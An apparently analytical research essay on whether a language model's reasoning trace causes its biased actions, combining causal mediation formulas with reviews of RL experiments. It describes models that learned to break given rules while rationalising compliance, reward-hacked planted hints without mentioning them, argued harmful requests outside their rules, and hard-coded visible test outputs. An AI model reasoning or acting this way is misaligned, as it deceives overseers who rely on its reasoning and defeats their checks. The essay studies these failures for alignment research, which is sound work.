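# Does the Reasoning Cause the Rule-Breaking? Separating Bias in a Model's Reasoning Text from Bias in Its Choice of Action

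## The two places where a bias can sit

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Training sometimes leaves such a model with a habit that its instructions forbid, and the model may then break the instructions while arguing that it is following them. Howe and Carroll (2025) give an example in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to recommend a quick reward over a larger delayed one, then gave it a written "constitution" that asked for the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model recommended the immediate payoff. In its reasoning, it misread the constitution's helpfulness principle and played down the value creation principle with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". A stronger model, which Howe and Carroll used to grade reasoning, judged the argument to be genuine.

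That argument may have caused the recommendation, in which case the model would have recommended the delayed payoff if it had reasoned fairly. Or the model may have been going to make the same recommendation anyway, and the argument is just what it writes when it has to write something first. The text looks the same in both cases, so we have to intervene to find out which is true, because closer reading won't settle it.

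A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer. The action is the final output that people judge, such as an answer, a recommendation, a piece of code, or a command to a tool. Reinforcement learning, the training method at issue here, typically rewards outcomes. The model produces several responses to a request, a program or a second model scores each one, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In Howe and Carroll's choice tasks, the score was 1 for recommending the favoured option and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for bad formatting. The score did not depend on the argument the model gave. The model could therefore score 1 by learning to argue for the quick payoff and then follow its own argument, or by learning to pick the quick payoff regardless of what it had just written.

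### Two factors

Write $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for the reasoning trace and $a$ for the action. The probability that the model produces a given trace and then a given action is

$$\pi(r,a\mid x)=\pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,r).$$

*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives the same identity in different notation. The identity is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any model, however the model works internally. The factor $\pi(r\mid x)$ is the trace-writing step, which describes how likely the model is to write each trace given the prompt. The factor $\pi(a\mid x,r)$ is the action step, which describes how likely the model is to take each action given both the prompt and the trace.

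A bias in the trace-writing step means that the model writes arguments for the quick payoff too often, compared with some reference such as the same model before training. The action step may meanwhile be a perfectly fair reader that draws the conclusion anyone would draw from such a text. A bias in the action step shows up differently. Hand the model an even-handed trace, or one that comes down in favour of waiting, and it still recommends the quick payoff. What an observer sees from outside is only how often the model takes the action,

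$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_r \pi(r\mid x)\,\pi(a\mid x,r),$$

and many different pairs of factors give the same number.

("Place" is slightly misleading here, since one set of weights computes both factors. There is no reasoning module to take out and inspect. The two places are places in the model's behaviour, and training that targets one of them can easily move the other.)

Experimenters can study the action step on its own by prefilling, which means placing text at the start of the model's response and letting the model continue from there. If the text is a trace that the model wrote under another prompt, or that another model wrote, this is called a transplant. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives a simple example of prefilling. The experimenters inserted a hint into the thinking section of three reasoning models, let each model continue, and counted how often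 an expected element still appeared in the answer, with 100 samples for each of 50 queries. A large drop means that the inserted text affected the answer. If the count doesn't change, the trace may have no effect on the answer, at least for that hint.

The weak point of prefilling is that a model may treat text it didn't write differently from its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, altered single numbers in worked additions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the model's immediate output followed the altered number only 39.3 percent of the time. When the model was allowed to keep writing, it explicitly corrected the error in 73 percent of the 60 continuations the researchers labelled by hand. They explain that the edit itself can cause the model to reach its answer in a way it otherwise wouldn't have. If so, the model may have relied on its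 written steps before the edit, even if editing them doesn't change its answer.

### Direct and indirect effects

The split between the two factors has an older counterpart in causal statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, illustrates it with discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may influence the employer's decision directly. It may also influence the applicant's qualifications, which then influence the decision. A court hearing a discrimination case cares about the direct route only. (The direct effect itself goes back to Robins and Greenland in 1992, who called it "pure"; Pearl kept the definition and renamed it "natural", as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts.)

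Put the prompt in place of the applicant's sex, the trace in place of the qualifications and the action in place of the hiring decision. Let $x$ be a prompt with the feature that supposedly causes the bias, and $x^*$ a reference prompt without it. Pearl's formulas for the simplest case then become

$$\text{Total}=\pi(a\mid x)-\pi(a\mid x^*)$$

$$\text{Direct}=\sum_r\big[\pi(a\mid x,r)-\pi(a\mid x^*,r)\big]\,\pi(r\mid x^*)$$

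$$\text{Indirect}=\sum_r\pi(a\mid x^*,r)\,\big[\pi(r\mid x)-\pi(r\mid x^*)\big]$$

The total effect is the difference in how often the model takes the action under the two prompts. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter keeps the traces the model writes under the reference prompt and changes only the prompt before them, so any change in the action doesn't come through the trace. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the reference prompt and uses traces written under the other prompt, so any change in the action must come through the text. In the hiring case, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men acquired women's qualifications.

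The same formulas also divide up a bias that comes from training rather than from a prompt. In that case, $x$ stands for the trained model and $x^*$ for the model before training.

Pearl worried about whether anyone could measure these quantities, because in medicine the direct effect requires testing the same patient both with and without the treatment. Measurement is much easier with a language model, since an experimenter can sample a trace under $x^*$, paste it after $x$, and read off the probability of the action. Hidden common causes of the trace and the action, a serious problem in the medical case, don't prevent this measurement either, because apart from the randomness of sampling, the action depends only on the weights and the text so far. The remaining problem, which Kang and colleagues raise, is that $\pi(a\mid x,r)$ may be peculiar for a trace the model would never have written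 after $x$.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he gets a certain treatment, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. Treat him while holding his aspirin at zero and nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. Give him the aspirin alone and, assuming that aspirin does nothing by itself, nothing happens again. Yet the treatment as he actually takes it works. Subtracting the formulas above shows where the missing part went:

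$$\text{Total}-\text{Direct}-\text{Indirect}=\sum_r\big[\pi(a\mid x,r)-\pi(a\mid x^*,r)\big]\big[\pi(r\mid x)-\pi(r\mid x^*)\big]$$

This is an interaction between the two factors, and there is no reason to expect it to be small. A model might be inclined by its training towards the quick payoff but take it only when its trace contains an excuse. The trained model then follows the rule when given the fair trace, and the untrained model follows it even when given the excuse. Both effects come out near zero, although the trained model regularly breaks the rule when the excuse is in its trace. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out two ways of splitting the total that add up exactly. One measures the indirect effect with $x$ already in place, which credits the interaction to the text; the other credits it to the direct route.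 Any claim about what share of a bias "runs through the reasoning" therefore depends partly on which split is used.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) is an early application of this analysis to reasoning chains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied it to biasing hints. One hint told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which could be right or wrong but was never the model's own first choice. They then examined traces that never mentioned the professor. The indirect effect of this hint was clearly different from zero in all three of their small instruction-tuned models, on all three question sets, so these traces still carried part of the hint's influence. With other hints, the direct effect generally dominated when the answer stood in a metadata tag, and the indirect effect did when black squares marked the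 answer in the examples. The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, so some of the traces classed as not mentioning it probably did. Still, both routes seem to exist, and their proportions depend on the case.

### Three causal pictures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sorted models into four types by the causal links between instruction, reasoning and answer. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In the common cause type, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. In the full connection type, the instruction affects the reasoning, and both affect the answer. In the isolation type, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects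 the answer. To tell the types apart, the researchers held one part fixed and changed another.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, behaved in opposite ways on two kinds of arithmetic. On grade-school word problems, putting random numbers in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74 percent to 2 percent, while a misleading suggestion in the instruction had no effect as long as the reasoning stayed fixed. This pattern is a causal chain, in which the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning. On long additions, the random numbers made almost no difference (78 percent against 76), but the misleading suggestion lowered accuracy to 23 percent even though the worked steps were unchanged.

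*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on newer models, found that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers come closer to the causal chain, while models trained to imitate a larger model's traces do not. DeepSeek-R1, the main example, fitted the chain on five of six tasks. But the text that mattered was the worked solution R1 writes after its long thinking phase. Scrambling parts of the thinking while holding the solution fixed changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. All of these tasks also have right answers, unlike a choice between now and later. Fu and colleagues expect real behaviour to be a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

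Bao and colleagues describe the common-cause case as a model explaining a "latent belief" about the answer. This covers two situations. The action step may not depend on the trace at all, or the model may settle on an action early, in an internal state that then shapes both the trace and the action. The second situation is early commitment, which an analysis with only three variables can't represent. Including it gives three causal pictures relevant to a biased action, and four kinds of experiment provide evidence about them. Freezing keeps the trace and changes the prompt; transplanting does the reverse. Ablation removes all or part of the trace. A probe is a small classifier used to predict the coming action from the model's internal activations, ideally before the first word of reasoning.

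| Picture | Freeze the trace, change the prompt | Transplant a trace | Ablate the trace | Probe before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text produces the action | The action stays as it was | The action follows the new trace | The bias shrinks or disappears | The probe finds only what the prompt already gives away |
| The action step ignores the text | The action changes with the prompt | The action stays as it was | The bias remains | Either result: the decision may form early or only at the action |
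| An early commitment shapes both | The action changes as far as the commitment bypasses the text | The action follows the new trace as far as the commitment travels through the text | The bias shrinks to the same extent | The probe reads the action, and altering the internal state alters trace and action |

The last row is the difficult case because its first three cells can fall anywhere in the range between the other two rows. Suppose the prompt puts the model into an internal state that affects the action only by leading the model to write a one-sided argument, which then leads it to the action. The direct effect is then zero, and either transplanting a fair trace or deleting the argument removes the bias. Every test on the text gives the same result as it would if the model had been unbiased until it started writing. The internal state does not appear in the formulas because it depends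 on the prompt, so $\pi(r\mid x)$ already includes its effect.

The tests are still correct in such a case, because the text does transmit the bias to the action, even though the bias didn't originate in the text. But showing that the text transmits the bias doesn't show whether the decision came before the text.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, offer a vivid example. They studied whether a model calls a software tool or not, and found an internal direction that predicted the choice before any reasoning. Then they pushed the model along it. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, Qwen3-4B normally explains that it cannot play music. Under the push it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the right response was to set the volume to 100, and did so. A reader of that trace would see a silly argument leading to a silly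 action, and would have no way of knowing that the experimenters had supplied the conclusion. (They kept pushing while the model wrote, so the push may also have reached the action directly. The example shows a trace bending to fit an outside cause, and leaves open how much the trace then contributed.)

Probe results are also ambiguous. Before the model starts reasoning, its internal state depends only on the prompt. If the prompt lists no suitable tool, a probe can predict that the model won't call one, even if the model works this out honestly in its trace. Prediction alone is thus weak evidence that the model committed to an action before reasoning. Altering the state is a stronger test, but the results are mixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some success in decoding the final answer early from one reasoning model, but little success in changing the answer by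 steering. Reading the state late doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because by then it may contain information copied from the trace, as *Why2Speak* (2026) points out. In the model examined there, the decision formed late in the reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with early commitment as a general rule.

### Motivated reasoning and unfaithfulness

Howe and Carroll call their model's behaviour motivated reasoning, a term from psychology. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion and searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support it. Here the term refers to the directional kind, which leans towards a conclusion favoured in advance, stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it.

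Kunda thought that such reasoning affects what people conclude. On her account, people can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often give up the conclusion when they fail. Motivated reasoning therefore differs from rationalization, which justifies a decision that other causes have already fixed. Removing the justification could change a motivated reasoner's conclusion but would leave a rationalizer's decision the same. Motivated reasoning is also a good candidate for the interaction above, since it requires both the wish and the argument. Whether language models resemble Kunda's subjects in this respect is an empirical question that can't be settled by a one-sided trace.

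Faithfulness is a separate property. Zaman and Srivastava use Jacovi and Goldberg's standard definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it matches the process by which the model actually reached its output. A trace is therefore faithful to the extent that it describes what determined the action. An incomplete trace isn't necessarily false, since one that omits the professor's hint may still accurately describe the steps the hint led to.

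Howe and Carroll insist that the two properties are independent, and they seem right. Suppose the model in the opening case weighed the options in the biased way it wrote down, and recommended the quick payoff as a result. Then its trace is both motivated and faithful. A trace can also be balanced but unfaithful, if it gives a careful argument that had nothing to do with how the model chose. So we can't infer from a trace's bias that it misreports the model's process, or from its faithfulness that the reasoning was fair.

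Where the bias sits affects whether changing the reasoning would change the conduct. If the bias is in the trace-writing step and reaches the action through the text, training the model to argue fairly also gets it to act properly, and someone who reads the traces can intervene before the action. If the bias is in the action step, the same training produces a model that argues fairly and still takes the quick reward. That is arguably worse than before, because the bad argument was at least a visible sign of the problem. If the model commits to an action early and the commitment works through the text, correcting one trace corrects one action, but the model will probably write another bad argument the next time it gets the prompt. A lasting repair would have to change whatever causes the model to write such arguments.

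## Rule-breaking with a justification after reinforcement learning

Howe and Carroll trained five models, including the one whose reasoning text suggested that it might not need the larger reward in a year. Their experiment is a simple demonstration of a model learning a habit and then generating an argument that a rule against the habit permits it. Because they designed the training, we know exactly what it rewarded.

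### Training the habit

All five models started as Llama 3 8B Instruct. Howe and Carroll trained them with low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. One model learned to comply with requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 requests that a model should refuse. They dropped 100 requests that asked for copyrighted text, because such a small model couldn't recite song lyrics or book passages.

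The other four models were trained on everyday choices. In 288 of these, one option guaranteed a middling outcome and the other was a gamble. In another 299, one option gave a smaller benefit immediately and the other gave a larger benefit later. Each set was used in two training runs that rewarded opposite choices. The four settings, Risky, Safe, Now and Later, are named after the choice the constitution calls for in the test, so the model in the Later setting had learned to recommend the immediate benefit. About a fifth of each set was held back for testing, giving 58 to 62 test problems per setting.

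In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, each with a thinking section followed by an answer. The everyday choices used the 1-or-0 score described earlier, with 0 for an unclear recommendation too. For HarmBench, a second copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct rated each response from 1 (complete refusal) to 10 (complete compliance). Instead of taking a single rating, Howe and Carroll read off the probability $p_i$ that this copy gave to each rating $i$, and used the average

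$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,p_i.$$

They kept only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt and passed them to KTO, a training method that makes responses labelled good more likely and responses labelled bad less likely. The updated model then wrote 16 new responses, and the process repeated for ten rounds in total. With a suitable learning rate, the models usually reached the maximum reward by the end.

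Two details of this procedure matter for locating the bias. First, Howe and Carroll picked arbitrarily among responses that tied for the best score. Ties must have been common in the choice settings, where nearly every score was 0 or 1, so among well-formatted responses that recommended the favoured option, one with a fair argument was as likely to be selected as one with a bad argument. Second, the constitution was absent from training, so the models were never rewarded for misreading its principles.

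### Adding a constitution

The constitution appeared only at test time, in the instructions before each problem. In the choice settings, it had two general principles that called for helpfulness and clarity, and two that specified which kind of option to recommend. The HarmBench version instructed the model to consider the intent behind a request, the risks of answering, and how its response would reduce those risks.

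In all five settings, the models followed the constitution less and less as training went on. In one example, two models trained in opposite directions each went against their constitution and justified the choice. The problem offers a choice between a garden that may hold hidden treasures and a grove that is certain to contain several useful tools. The model trained to play safe received a constitution requiring the highest potential payoff. It chose the grove and wrote that the highest potential reward was the certainty of finding the tools. The model trained to gamble received a constitution requiring security. It chose the garden and wrote that the safety principle favored the grove, but that "in this case, the potential reward is worth the risk".

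The HarmBench model changed in a similar way. After one round of training, it described a request for help buying illegal drugs as harmful and planned to write about the dangers of drug use. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request didn't promote harm to any particular person or group, so the harmlessness principle didn't forbid an answer.

To measure this change, Howe and Carroll gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the constitution, the problem and the reasoning, and had it score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Average scores rose in every setting, from mostly genuine before training to highly motivated at the end. Gemini's scores matched a human's exactly on 27 of 50 examples and were within one point on 46, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.802. This must be a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, because an unweighted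 kappa can't exceed the share of exact matches, here 54 percent. Gemini is therefore decent at judging roughly how motivated a trace looks, but less good at giving the exact score.

The judge was also hard to calibrate. In the first version of their paper, Howe and Carroll report that early in training, the model trained to play safe followed the risk-seeking constitution almost 60 percent of the time, but the judge rated only 45 percent of its reasoning as mostly genuine or better. At the next step, the judge gave that rating to only 35 percent, while compliance was still well above 40 percent. They took the gap to mean that the judge was flagging honest reasoning as motivated. With an earlier wording of its instructions, the judge had missed 20 percent of the motivated reasoning. More generally, automated monitors sometimes accept a rule-breaking answer after reading the model's argument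 for it but reject the same answer when they see it alone.

The rise in scores closely tracks the fall in compliance, but the scores don't measure how much the models' arguments influenced their recommendations. If the constitution clearly calls for the delayed payoff, there is no good argument that it calls for the immediate one. A model that recommends the immediate payoff while claiming to apply the constitution will therefore write a bad argument, whatever caused the recommendation. The scores do confirm that the models kept claiming to comply, when they could have ignored the constitution or openly rejected it.

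### The order of the instructions

The test instructions in the four choice settings are a more specific reason for doubt, because they asked for more than a recommendation based on the constitution. They first asked the model what it wanted to do, then told it to go through the principles and explain how each one supported its choice. If the choice seemed to conflict with a principle, the model was to "explain how your choice actually fulfills them". Finally, it had to justify the choice once more.

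These instructions call for a justification after the fact. A model that prefers the quick payoff and follows them will state that preference, then find support for it in every principle, including those that plainly oppose it. A person given the same instructions might well write something similar. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the untrained model received them too and mostly reasoned genuinely. But training may have changed only the preference, and following the instructions may then have produced the one-sided argument.

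This complicates the division between the trace-writing step and the action step, because the stated preference is part of the trace. If the model writes "I would choose Path B" in its first lines and later copies that choice into its answer, the bias passes through the text, and an experiment that replaced the whole trace would find a large indirect effect. But the argument about the principles might contribute nothing to that effect. To test whether it does, an experimenter would have to replace the opening preference and the later argument separately.

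Howe and Carroll acknowledge that asking for a preference first produces more motivated reasoning, but they argue that the effect doesn't depend on asking. They wrote stricter instructions that never ask what the model wants. Under these, the model analyses the options, weighs the trade-offs and applies the principles before forming a recommendation. Compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell over the course of training, and motivated reasoning still rose, though less smoothly. The HarmBench test also supports their argument, because it showed the same trend without asking for a preference first.

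The reply refutes the claim that the instructions created the whole effect. It is harder to say how much of the effect they did create, because the stricter version changes the order and also practically dictates the answer. In the Later setting, for instance, it tells the model to explain why it should choose the delayed option, and then to provide its "recommendation for the long-term, strategic option". Higher compliance could come from the new order or from the much plainer command. The remaining violations are more striking, though, because the model had to disregard an instruction that named the right answer.

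The order of the text also does not show when the model made its decision. A model instructed to write an analysis first and a recommendation last can do so even if it settled on the quick payoff before it began writing.

### What the experiment leaves open

All three causal pictures are compatible with a fall in compliance and a rise in the judge's scores. Even a model whose reasoning text has no effect on its action would show both trends if it tended to write reasons that fit the answer it was about to give. Howe and Carroll aimed to find out whether the reasoning was biased, not to distinguish between the three pictures. They didn't remove, swap or freeze any trace, so their results don't favour one picture over the others.

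Because training didn't include a constitution, the models can't have learned that particular misreadings of particular principles earn reward. They must have learned something more general, such as a leaning towards one kind of option, which then affected how they wrote about principles they hadn't met in training. This makes it less likely that the bias is a set of memorized excuses. But a general leaning could still affect the choice of action through the reasoning text, directly, or both.

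A model can also easily choose an action in these tasks without relying on its reasoning text, because choosing between a reward now and a larger one later takes no calculation that it would need to write down. Howe and Carroll say that their tasks don't require reasoning, and they ask whether motivated reasoning would be weaker on tasks that do, which their experiment can't answer.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and report no error bars. With 60 test problems, a compliance rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way from sampling alone, and variation between training runs would add to that. They also left out many other runs and prompt variations, which they say added nothing new or were replaced by later designs. The direction of the result is probably reliable, since all five settings agree and two pairs of them reward opposite choices. Small differences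 between settings or between neighbouring rounds are less reliable. All the results come from one small model, whose training rewarded the unwanted behaviour on every prompt. Howe and Carroll wonder what would happen if only 5 percent of the training data were bad, which is closer to what a developer might do by accident.

### Reward hacks that the trace doesn't mention

Howe and Carroll's models discussed the rule they broke, but in another 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model whose reasoning usually left out the reason for its answer. They were studying reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

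Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In one version, the hint was a fragment of the code that would grade the response. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for choosing that wrong answer, and it learned to choose it on more than 99 percent of the prompts. In more than half of the test environments, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

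The model often made up a case for the wrong answer. In one example from Anthropic, a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk included a hint pointing to fish. The model wrote a long explanation of why fish was correct and never mentioned the hint. In another example, the model reasoned its way to the factually correct answer, then abruptly switched to the hinted one without giving a reason.

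The abrupt switch is the more useful example for locating the bias. The reasons in that trace support the right answer, so they can't have led the model to the wrong one. The hint must have influenced the answer by some route other than the stated argument. The final lines of the trace may still matter, because they name the wrong option before the model gives its answer, but they contain no argument for it.

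An invented argument for fish is harder to interpret. The model may have chosen fish because of the hint and then added the argument, or the hint may have led it to write an argument that it then followed. The trace's omission of the hint doesn't settle this, since Zaman and Srivastava found that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. These traces rarely mentioned the hint, which is strong evidence that they were unfaithful but much weaker evidence that they had no effect on the choice.

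Anthropic also tested whether harder tasks would make models rely more on their written reasoning, and so describe it more honestly. The researchers trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct results. At first, the model became more likely to mention a hint it had used, by a relative 63 percent on one set of test questions and 41 percent on another. The rates then levelled off at 28 and 20 percent, even with much more training. This suggests that rewarding results on tasks that need reasoning helps somewhat, but the test questions were still easy enough to answer without written reasoning. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the artificial hints and the multiple-choice format.

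### The same conduct with and without an argument

In Howe and Carroll's test, the rules appeared only in the prompt. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the rules into the model before rewarding it for breaking them. This let them compare models with and without such training.

They started with GPT-OSS-20B and wrote constitutions with five rules. Some were serious, such as avoiding harm and being honest. Others were deliberately odd, such as preferring six particular cheeses, which made it easy to check that the model had learned the constitution. The model was trained in three stages, first on synthetic documents about the rules, then on its own answers written with a constitution in view, and finally through reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the constitution.

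The next stage used reinforcement learning to push the models in the opposite direction, rewarding them for answering harmful requests, but only when someone had reworded the requests in a particular style. The judges that set the reward saw only the final answer, not the reasoning. On new requests in this style, the original GPT-OSS-20B's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 percent to 82 percent after 60 steps, while the models that had learned the constitution reached 60 percent. After 120 steps, their averages were between 85 and 91 percent, compared with 92 percent for the original model.

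The models still reasoned very differently. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply. One described the weapon in a request as only a small one, and another noted that a crime wasn't violent. The original model argued this way before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. It often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

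The original model, then, could learn the harmful behaviour without usually arguing a rule away, so such an argument isn't necessary for the behaviour in general. The arguments could still help cause the behaviour in the other models, because training in the constitution may have created an obstacle that those models overcame by finding an exception.

If so, we might expect that the rule against harm slowed their learning. Khursheed and colleagues tested this by repeating the process with a constitution that left the rule out. After 60 steps, this model gave harmful answers to 58.7 percent of the requests, within the range of 55.0 to 64.3 percent for the models that had learned the rule. So the slowdown didn't come specifically from that rule, which counts somewhat against the idea that the model had to argue past an obstacle. However, GPT-OSS-20B already refuses many harmful requests because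 of its original training, so it had a rule against harm even when the constitution didn't include one.

They also tried a limited intervention on the reasoning text. After 60 steps, they started the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution, and compared this with a neutral opening about restating the problem. The reminder reduced harmful answers in 11 of 12 trained models, but most of the learned behaviour remained. The two openings led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 request-model pairs. In 524 of those, the model refused after the reminder and answered after the neutral opening; in the other 153, the reverse happened. Some of these differences are presumably due to chance, since the model's responses vary between samples, but chance alone wouldn't produce such a large imbalance.

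The opening words of the trace therefore influence what the model does to some extent. It is still unclear how much the whole trace influences it, because the model wrote everything after the reminder and could still write an argument that the constitution didn't cover the request.

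## How reward changes the reasoning tokens and the action tokens

A model can earn an outcome reward by changing its reasoning, its action step or both, so the reward alone doesn't determine where a bias will appear. That also depends on how training distributes the reward over the text, and on any other pressure on the text, such as a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

### One score for every token

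Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rollout is one complete response that the model writes during training. If its tokens are $y_1,\dots,y_T$, with the trace first and the action after it, the log-probability of the rollout is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\pi(r,a\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

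$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

It then changes the weights in the direction $A_i\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, with some limits on the size of the step. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage $A_i$. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem 16 times and gets a reward of 1 for each of the four attempts that pass the tests and 0 for the rest. The advantage is 1.73 for each passing rollout and −0.58 for each failing one. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the passing rollouts with the same weight of 1.73, including the line of code that passed the test, a useful deduction in the trace, and the phrase "let me think about this carefully".

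A single update therefore reinforces phrases that merely accompany success along with those that produce it. Over many updates, much of this cancels out. Suppose the model chooses between several phrases at some point in its trace, and write $p_k$ for the probability of phrase $k$, $Q_k$ for the average reward after choosing it, and $V$ for the average reward over all the phrases. The expected push on the model's score for phrase $k$ is proportional to

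$$p_k\,(Q_k-V).$$

If the choice of phrase makes no difference to what the model does later, then $Q_k=V$ and the expected push is zero. The model picks the phrase at random given the text so far, so if a phrase is followed by more reward on average at a fixed point in the text, it causes that increase.

But training uses a limited number of samples, so a phrase that has no effect can become more common by chance, and the reward won't correct this. The reasoning and the actions also share weights, so an update that makes the model more likely to write a successful action will change the wording of its traces too, even where that wording has no effect. Howe and Carroll's method was probably prone to such accidents, since it learned from only one winner and one loser per prompt and picked arbitrarily among ties.

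### Text that outlives its use

Some researchers use the term "vestigial reasoning" for phrases that remain in the trace after they stop affecting the action, by analogy with vestigial organs. Such a phrase may have become common because it once helped to earn reward, or because it happened to appear alongside it.

If a model is rewarded for approving every Canadian loan applicant and rejecting every American, its recommendations at first follow its written assessments. A trace that describes a Canadian's finances favorably leads to an approval and a reward, so training reinforces favorable descriptions of Canadians. The same updates also strengthen any direct link between "Canadian" in the prompt and "approve" in the answer. Once that link is strong enough, the model approves Canadians whatever the trace says about their finances. Favorable and unfavorable descriptions then earn the same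 reward, so training does not remove the favorable ones. This example comes from *Do Models Say What They Learn*, where the model's recommendations came to match the nationality rule about 99.5 percent of the time, although it never gave nationality as a reason.

This argument shows that a trace could become idle, but not that it must. If the model's traces already produce the rewarded action every time, all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and training does not strengthen a direct link from prompt to action. The model may therefore keep using whichever route it learns first, through the trace or directly from the prompt. More training, or noise that makes the traces less reliable, could still favour the direct link later.

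A length penalty should remove idle text. *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* describes training two small models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on mathematics problems using GRPO with such a penalty. The more the training shortened the reasoning, the more faithful the models became on a separate multiple-choice test with planted hints. Less idle text could explain part of this, but not all of it, because the trained models were also more faithful among responses of equal length.

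### Giving credit only to the reasoning

If a direct link can form because training adjusts the whole rollout, restricting which parts of the rollout can change the weights should affect where the behaviour appears. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) tested this on models learning to repair buggy code. The reward depended only on tests the models could see. The models learned to write a lookup table that returned the expected outputs without fixing the program. They soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. Under ordinary GRPO, the trace almost never contained the lookup table, even though the final code often did.

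One of their alternatives, CoT Gradient, keeps the rollouts, rewards and advantages the same but updates the weights only through the computation at the reasoning tokens. Success in the final code still counts, because the model draws on its reasoning tokens when it writes the code. Training no longer directly adjusts the computation at the prompt and answer tokens, but that computation still changes because it uses the same weights. With this method, the model still hacked the tests, but the lookup table started to appear in its reasoning as it began to exploit the table, so a reader could see the hack.

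Where training assigns credit therefore affects whether the trace shows the hack. The details of the method matter too, since another variant, which stopped training from directly reinforcing the answer's attention to the prompt, produced code-repair traces that showed the hack no more often than before.

A lookup table in the trace doesn't prove that the model needed to write it there. Jia and colleagues have better evidence on this from Gemma 3 1B, a small model they trained on arithmetic problems where the prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75 percent of the time. They changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measured how far each change moved the model's answer probabilities. During training with ordinary outcome reward, the answer came to depend more on the copy in the prompt and less on the copy in the trace. CoT Gradient, which changes how credit is assigned,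 largely prevented this shift, and the trace mattered at least about as much as the prompt.

### Splitting the change in two

A standard measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi$ for the trained one. To compute the divergence, sample responses from the trained model, take the logarithm of how much more likely each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$, and average. Because the probability of a response is the product of the trace-writing step and the action step, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

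$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(r,a\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(r,a\mid x)\big)
={}& D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(r\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(r\mid x)\big)\\
&+\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi(r\mid x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a\mid x,r)\,\|\,\pi_0(a\mid x,r)\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first part is the change in the trace-writing step, which measures how unusual the trained model's traces would be coming from the starting model. The second part is the expected change in the action step, which measures how differently the two models act after the same trace, averaged over the traces the trained model writes. Both parts can be broken down into sums over tokens, so an experimenter can add up the divergence separately for the reasoning and the code.

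If the first part is zero, training has not changed the distribution of traces, so any change in behaviour must come from the action step. If the second part is zero, the trained model acts exactly as the starting model would after the same traces, so any change must come from the traces.

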